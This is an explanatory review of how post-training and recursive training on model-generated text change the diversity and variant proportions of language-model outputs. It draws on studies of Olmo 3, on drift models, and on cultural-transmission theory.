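West and Potts sampled the moves at temperature 1 without truncation, so decoding doesn't explain the differences. But the experiments measure distance from even odds, not from frequencies in the corpus. People who pick a random number also favour 7, so a model that copied its corpus in exact proportion might well do the same. The results show that post-training concentrates a model's choices, but not which model is closer to its training text.

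*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a version from each training stage. They trained a "Think" line on reasoning traces, an "Instruct" line on more varied conversations, and a third group by reinforcement learning alone, all from the same base model with 7 billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues generated sixteen outputs for each prompt in fifteen tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

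| | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

The largest drop in diversity came at the stage that uses cross-entropy loss, which is consistent with proportional copying. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million texts written by only two teacher models, and a student that copied those texts in exact proportion would still lose most of the base model's variety because the texts lacked it. The Instruct line supports this explanation. Its fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, used more varied sources, and recovered a median 40% of the lost diversity.

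Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 38% of the decline remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. Variety also fell more in meaning than in wording. In story writing, vocabulary became more varied while the stories became more alike, although an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

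The absolute figures need care because all the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which would turn a 70/30 choice into 80/20 even in the base model. The comparison therefore measures how much variety post-training removed from outputs that decoding had already narrowed.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), a smaller comparison, measures the stylistic divergence of four base models and their instruction-trained versions. It finds no statistically significant increase in any pair and concludes that instruction training does not make the divergence worse. But the average score rose in three of the four pairs, in one case from 8 to 105, and the data are so noisy that the test could easily have missed a real increase.

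Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrowing is already latent in base models. They asked three base models to complete metaphors about time and other topics. When the prompt began "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 produced varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases.

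They also fine-tuned the Llama model on about a thousand examples. Adding one example of the image that the model already favoured for a topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, while adding one example of a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. The model needed five to seven copies to learn the food metaphor.

The prompting result is compatible with proportional copying, because a cheerful assistant's opening is part of the context, and text that follows such an opening may well contain more stock metaphors than text in general. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining corpora directly, though a preliminary check suggested that corpus frequency alone doesn't predict which outputs converge. They also sampled with a nucleus cut-off of 0.9, which somewhat increases the share of common images.

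### Do the pretrained proportions matter if users never see them?

Greedy decoding makes the proportionality of pretraining irrelevant, because a chatbot that always gives the majority answer does so whether its base model gave that answer a probability of 51% or 99%. Few users ever sample from a base model at temperature 1, so a study of what users read has to measure the finished system rather than rely on a result about the pretraining loss.

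The pretrained odds are still a factor in the RLHF formula. If β = 1 and 70% of people prefer an answer, pretrained odds of 7 to 3 in its favour give it a share of 84.5% after RLHF, while odds of 9 to 1 give it 95.5%. With the same preference, an answer at 0.1% in the base model would reach only 0.2%. The proportions learned in pretraining therefore affect how much of a minority variant survives, although RLHF changes them.

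A model can also relearn proportions from data. Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If the data splits 70/30, this is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, and for a model that splits 90/10 it is 0.82, which is 1.41 times as high. They prove that the gap between the model's collision probability and the data's can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence, so a model close enough to the minimum of the cross-entropy loss must have nearly the right diversity.

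Fine-tuning four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys brought their median ratios close to 1 on every survey, given enough examples. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning that their answers were too uniform. Fine-tuning on human solutions to programming tasks also moved the ratios towards 1, from starting values between 0.74 and 1.64. These ratios were based on the structure of the programs instead of exact matches.

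A ratio of 1 is necessary for proportional copying but doesn't prove it, since a model that reversed a 70/30 split would have the same collision probability, 0.58. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tests a related kind of fine-tuning on twelve models, with requests such as naming a city or a mammal. The fine-tuning often spread probability over more of the plausible answers, but the share of distinct outputs fell for most of the Llama prompts.

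Prompting can recover some variety without further training. A developer with access to a base model can use a plain completion prompt, as Fortier and colleagues did, or change the examples in the prompt. When they used metaphors about nature as examples, the outputs shifted towards images such as mist, seeds and fog. Changing the examples makes other variants available, but the proportions then depend on the examples.

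Sampling differently is less reliable. If post-training had only squared the odds, turning 7:3 into 49:9, a temperature of 2 would restore them exactly. But post-training changes different probabilities by different amounts, and a temperature of 2 also makes nonsense more likely at every token. West and Potts found that the bias in random numbers persisted when they used temperature to account for differences in entropy. Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing the reasoning the Think models write before answering lowered accuracy without restoring variety. They conclude that changes at inference time alone can't repair the loss.

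Drawing more samples helps to find variants but does not change their probabilities. A variant that post-training has reduced from 30% to 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred samples, but a user who counted the samples would still think it rare. A variant that nucleus sampling has cut off will not appear however many samples are drawn.

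## What happens when models learn from the output of earlier models?

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If every model copied the variants in its corpus in exact proportion and was sampled at temperature 1, the average share of each variant would stay the same however long this chain of models grew. Small departures from proportional copying matter much more in a chain than in a single model, because each model learns from the shares that the previous one produced.

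### Copying with errors

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, asked how a tradition could survive if people copy badly. They were answering anthropologists who had argued that it could not, because a learner sees only behaviour and has to guess the idea behind it. In their second model, everyone holds idea A or idea B, and each newcomer observes ten people. The newcomer misreads each person's idea with probability 0.2, then adopts the idea that seems more common among the ten.

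If q is the share of the population that holds A, a randomly chosen person appears to hold A with probability

p = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

Suppose everybody holds A. Each person then appears to hold A with probability 0.8, and the newcomer goes wrong only by misreading at least five of the ten people sampled. Henrich and Boyd put the resulting error at about 0.02, a tenth of the individual rate. Their printed formula gives 0.033, because it counts a five-to-five split as a win for B. Splitting ties evenly gives 0.0196, which matches their figure.

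This majority rule is conformist in the strict sense over most of its range. For example, it raises a 70% share to 77%. Near unanimity, misreadings lower the share more than copying the majority raises it, so the share settles slightly below 100%.

If newcomers copy proportionally, they adopt A with a probability equal to the share of A's they think they saw. On average this probability is 0.2 + 0.6q, however many people they observe. Henrich and Boyd use the same formula for copying without a majority rule, by analogy with genetic mutation. The table starts with everyone holding A.

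| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of ten, ties split evenly | 100% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Proportional copying | 100% | 80% | 68% | 61% | 50.3% |

The tradition survives under the majority rule but disappears within a few generations under proportional copying. While A is in the majority, misreadings turn more A's into B's than B's into A's. Observing more people reduces chance variation but does not correct this systematic error. In the first generation, the share of apparent A's averages 80% whether the copier observes ten people or a million. It typically falls within 13 percentage points of that average with ten people and within 0.04 points with a million.

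Under the majority rule, observing more sources corrects the error. A newcomer who observed a hundred people who all held A would adopt B less than once in a billion times. Proportional copying instead preserves the proportions that reach the learner, including the errors.

### How large is a language model's copying error?

Henrich and Boyd chose a high error rate to grant their critics' premise. A language model receives the exact tokens, so its errors come from fitting the corpus imperfectly, not from misreading examples. The size of these errors varies widely. On Krestnikov's error-free corpus, models with 3.5 million parameters assigned 36% of their probability to answers that never appeared, while models with 86 million assigned 0.3%.

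Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology*, measured the error from one generation to the next. They trained a small neural network to inflect English verbs, sampled a form from it for every entry in its word list, trained a new network on those forms, and repeated this for three generations. Each network failed to reproduce between 0 and 3.6% of the forms it was given, even though the researchers deliberately stopped training early to keep the networks from memorising the list.

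If errors in both directions are equally likely, proportional copying multiplies a variant's distance from 50% by 1 − 2u in each generation, where u is the error rate. The distance halves in 1.4 generations at an error rate of 20%, in about nine at 3.6%, and in about 34 at 1%. With a 1% error rate, a variant that starts at 100% would still be at 95% after five generations. Henrich and Boyd's error rate of 20% therefore greatly exaggerates how fast a chain of well-fitted models loses its original proportions.

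An average error rate can hide much larger errors, though, as the verb experiment shows. The networks kept nearly all the irregular forms when they saw each verb form about as often as it occurs in real text. But when they saw every form equally often, irregular forms became rare in training and most vanished.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms kept, realistic frequencies | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
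| Irregular forms kept, equal frequencies | 39.2% | 37.1% | 34.0% |
| All forms miscopied from the previous generation, equal frequencies | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the first generation, the networks had an overall error of 3.6% but lost 61% of the irregular forms, producing "buyed" and "bringed" instead. A proportional copier would have kept "bought", because it was the only past tense of "buy" in the training data, however rarely the verb appeared. The networks instead followed the pattern of similar contexts, like the model in the earlier example that was trained on too few passages about Ann Smyth. Once most of the irregular forms had become regular, later networks copied the new forms almost perfectly, so little changed after that.

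The shares of irregular forms should be read with some caution. In the first row, the share of original forms rises to 100% after some had apparently been lost, which the paper doesn't explain. The paper also still contains a remark that some results "look fishy", referring to a third condition in which the researchers shuffled the frequencies of other verbs. The gap between realistic and equal frequencies is so large that these problems are unlikely to account for it.

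De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, studied invented languages passed down a chain of networks. Each network learned from its teacher how to express meanings as strings of 16 bits, then taught the next network. It saw only 320 examples, while there were 65,536 possible meanings. Systematic languages emerged because a learner that has seen so few examples has to guess the rest from a rule. When some meanings were much more common than others, the common ones kept arbitrary expressions for longer. But when some individual bits were more common than others, the languages failed to pass from one generation to the next at all.

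Errors are also rarely equal in both directions. Baxter, Blythe and colleagues (2006), in *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, represent such biases by a fixed table of probabilities that a speaker who intends one variant will produce another. With two variants, suppose that a fraction a of A's turn into B's and a fraction b of B's turn into A's. The share of A then settles at

b / (a + b).

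The final share of each variant depends on the ratio of the two error rates, not on their size. If 0.1% of A's become B and 0.3% of B's become A in each generation, the share of A moves to 75% wherever it started, although it takes about 173 generations to get halfway there. A better model therefore slows the effect of a content bias, but the bias still determines the final share.

### Losing variants by chance

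Even a model that copies variants in proportion to their frequency can lose rare ones, because it learns from a finite sample. Suppose a variant makes up 1% of one model's output in some context, and the next model trains on 100 passages of that output. The chance that none of them contains the variant is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the variant does appear, its average share is about 1.6%, so the average over all samples is still 1%. But a proportional copier never produces a variant it has not seen, so once a sample misses the variant, no later model in the chain produces it. With 10,000 passages, the chance of missing it is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

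Population geneticists call this random change drift. Their standard model, Wright–Fisher, forms each generation by sampling at random from the one before. After enough generations, only one variant remains. The average share across chains stays constant, so a variant that starts at 70% becomes the only variant in 70% of chains and disappears from the other 30%.

If each generation has N examples, the average time until only one variant remains is about 2N times the entropy of the starting shares in nats. For a 70/30 split this is 1.22N generations, or 122 generations with 100 examples and about 12,000 with 10,000. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves a related bound for models refitted by maximum likelihood. A symbol that occurs λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A symbol that occurs ten times has at least a 63%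 chance of surviving ten rounds, and one that occurs a hundred times is practically certain to survive them.

The speed of drift depends on how many relevant examples a context has, not on the size of the whole corpus. Drift should hardly affect the balance between "adviser" and "advisor" in a corpus of trillions of words, but it could quickly remove one of two accounts of an obscure event. Training may also add its own random variation, for example from the model's starting parameters, which would make drift faster than the sample size alone implies.

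Linguists have used the same mathematics to explain how languages change. In the utterance selection model of Baxter and colleagues, two speakers meet and each speaks a few times, choosing variants at random according to the frequencies in their memory. Both then add what they said and heard to their memories. The variants' shares change even if no speaker prefers any of them, because every conversation is a small sample. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016) compared historical changes with the Wright–Fisher model and concluded that chance plays an important role.

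Learners may also bring expectations to the data. Reali and Griffiths (2008), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, study how such expectations can make a language more regular as it passes through a chain of learners. A simple Bayesian learner behaves as if it had already seen α imaginary examples, half of each variant. After seeing k A's in n real examples, it estimates A's share as

(k + α/2) / (n + α).

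With α = 1 and seven A's in ten examples, the estimate is 68%. On average, this has the same effect as Henrich and Boyd's misreading with an error rate of α / (2(n + α)), which is 4.5% for ten examples but only 0.005% for 10,000. An error caused by prior expectations therefore shrinks as the data grow, while an error in reading the examples does not. In a long chain, chance variation shrinks just as fast, so more data slow the chain down but hardly change how much time it eventually spends at each share of A. If α is well below 1, it spends most of its time near 0 or 100%, so the language usually looks regular.

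*Words as alleles* (2010) shows that when Bayesian learners estimate the frequencies of variants and pass them on, the process is equivalent to a model of genetic drift. The model reproduces the S-shaped curve by which new forms often spread, without any selection between variants. This curve plots a variant's share against time, unlike the S-shaped transmission curve of a conformist learner. A form that takes over a language slowly, then quickly, then slowly again could therefore have done so by chance.

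### Sharpening in every generation

Drift has no preferred direction, but a temperature below 1 increases the majority variant's share every time a model generates training text. At a temperature of 0.8, the log-odds grow by a factor of 1.25 in each generation. The table shows the leading variant's share over generations, assuming that every model otherwise copies perfectly and that the samples are large enough to make chance negligible.

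| Generations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 70% | 70% | 74% | 79% | 93% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| Starting at 51% | 51% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 59% | 97% |

A four-point change in one generation would be easy to overlook in a single model, but within ten generations the effect almost eliminates the 30% variant. A near-even split lasts longer because there is only a small lead to amplify at first. Nucleus sampling can remove a rare variant as early as the first generation, and later models cannot recover it from the generated text.

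*Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (Blythe, 2015) compares drift with a majority bias in models of speakers who imitate one another. The bias adds a term proportional to x(1 − x)(2x − 1), where x is a variant's share, the same expression as in Boyd and Richerson's conformist formula. Without the bias, N speakers need a number of conversations proportional to N² to agree on one variant. In the naming game, a model in which successful conversations make speakers drop competing words, the number is proportional to N^1.5. For 10,000 speakers, this is about a hundred times fewer if the constants are similar.

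Bayesian learners show a related contrast between sampling and always choosing the most probable option. Dediu (2009) notes that in chains with one teacher and one pupil, samplers converge on their prior bias, while maximisers constrain the language less. This difference disappeared in more complex populations, where both kinds of learner behaved more like samplers. Results from a single chain may therefore not carry over to a model that learns from text by many other models.

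### Model collapse and the value of original text

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on recursively generated text see rare events and unusual wordings less often in each generation, until their output becomes repetitive. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known as model collapse in a 2024 paper in *Nature*.

*Position* (2025) describes a simple model that Shumailov and colleagues used to study this process. Each round draws D examples from a distribution over N outcomes and sets the new probabilities equal to the observed proportions. This is proportional copying with drift, and it ends when one outcome has all the probability. *Position* gives the expected time to reach that point as D log N rounds when all outcomes start equally likely. For two outcomes, using natural logarithms, this is 0.69D rounds, half the 1.39D that the standard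 drift formula gives, but both times are proportional to D.

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) also interprets the loss of diversity in language models as drift. But drift is too slow to fully explain this loss when a corpus has many examples of each variant. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* similarly notes that models close to maximum likelihood may need a very large number of rounds to forget fairly frequent words. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists finite samples, limited capacity and imperfect training as sources of error. If models collapse within a few rounds, the last two or the decoding settings are more likely causes than drift.

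The main remedy for drift is to keep the original text in the training data. Suppose each generation adds as much new text as the original corpus contained, and the next model trains on everything so far. A chance deviation in the tenth batch then shifts the overall share by only a tenth of its size, and adds only a hundredth of its variance. These contributions have a finite sum, so drift stays limited however many generations follow. With 100 examples per batch and a variant that starts at 70%, the share would typically stay within about four points of 70%. No variant would disappear, because the original examples would still be in the data.

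Systematic errors are harder to stop. The table shows the output of the tenth model in a chain for different training data in two cases, one with copying errors of 0.2 in both directions and one with perfect copying at a temperature of 0.8.

| Training data after the first generation | Errors of 0.2, variant starts at 100% | Temperature 0.8, variant starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 50.3% | 99.96% |
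| The original text and all output so far, in equal batches | 63.2% | 83.9% |
| Half original text, half the previous model's output | 71.4% | 79.5% |

Adding each round's output to the existing corpus slows the shift in the majority's share but does not stop it, because the original text becomes a smaller part of the corpus each round. If original text always makes up half of the corpus, the share eventually settles, though some way from its original value. If original text makes up only a tenth, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 would still take the majority from 70% to about 97%.

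Published results on accumulation mostly concern a model's overall error, not the proportions in which it produces variants. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites 2024 work showing that test error can stay bounded when real data is kept alongside the accumulated synthetic data. In the paper's own experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on school mathematics problems, training on accumulated synthetic data appeared to strengthen skills the model already had and weaken those it had barely learned. This suggests that a bounded average error may hide uneven changes.

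*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This can be consistent with the work on accumulation. If 0.1% of a corpus has the wrong proportions, the overall share of a variant can be wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points. But this error does not shrink as the corpus grows, so it eventually limits the gain from more data. How much human text a chain of models needs is still an open question, which *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calls a fundamental challenge.

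Using output from many models helps with only some of these problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that models are more fragile when their training corpus comes from a few synthetic sources rather than many. Different models may drift in different directions or have opposite biases, which would partly cancel when developers pool their output. Pooling doesn't help when the models all make the same error or all run at a low temperature, just as observing more people did not help Henrich and Boyd's newcomers once they copied proportionally.

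### How a 92% majority became 99.8%

*The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (Ring, 2026) reports an experiment that looks like conformist copying by a language model. It tested whether word order would change over ten generations, starting from GPT-2, already pretrained on English. The model scored sentences that put the subject first, as in "the dog barked", and sentences that put the verb first. The first generation gave 92% to subject-first order and 8% to verb-first order. Verb-first order had fallen below 1% by the fifth generation, and subject-first order had reached 99.8% by the tenth.

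Ring attributes the change to the handover between generations, which the paper describes as a filter that removes variation. But the paper also describes the handover as proportional, so an order that a model gave 50% probability appeared 50% of the time in the next training corpus. A proportional handover would keep a 92% share at 92%, so the change must have come from another step.

The most likely explanation is the learner's own preference. In a separate test, Ring found that GPT-2 gave verb-first sentences 4.82 bits more surprisal (negative log probability) than subject-first ones, or odds of about 28 to 1 in favour of subject-first order. If this preference adds to the evidence from the corpus in every generation, subject-first order gains each time. GPT-2 learned the preference from English text, where subject-first order is the overwhelming majority, but within Ring's chain it acts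 as a content bias, because it favours the same order whatever the chain's corpus contains.

The published numbers don't settle the matter. Ring does not say whether the program retrained GPT-2 in each generation or only reused its scores. The strength of the preference is also uncertain, because the text gives a constant 4.82 bits while the table lists margins between 0.02 and 1.28, one of them in favour of verb-first order. Neither a constant exponent nor a constant content bias fits the reported rise from 92% to 99.8% in nine steps. The exponent would have to be about 1.11, which would leave verb-first order at 2.4% in the fifth generation, and a constant content bias would leave it at 1.6%. Ring reports less than 1%, so the change was faster at the beginning than either rule predicts.

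Ring's other chains offer some support for the content-bias explanation. Every generation was a small transformer trained from scratch, with no prior knowledge of English. With the same proportional handover, subject-first order stayed between 49.0% and 52.4%, and no variant took over. However, a majority bias would hardly show so close to an even split. An exponent of 1.11 would raise 51% only to 51.5% in four generations. These chains also changed word length between generations, and some gave extra weight to certain words in the loss.

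Two further chains could separate the explanations. The first would start the pretrained model at 92% verb-first order, a share that a conformist learner would raise and a learner biased towards English word order would lower. The second would start the untrained models at 92% subject-first order, with words of constant length and an ordinary cross-entropy loss. If those models copy variants in proportion to their frequency, the share should still be close to 92% after ten generations.
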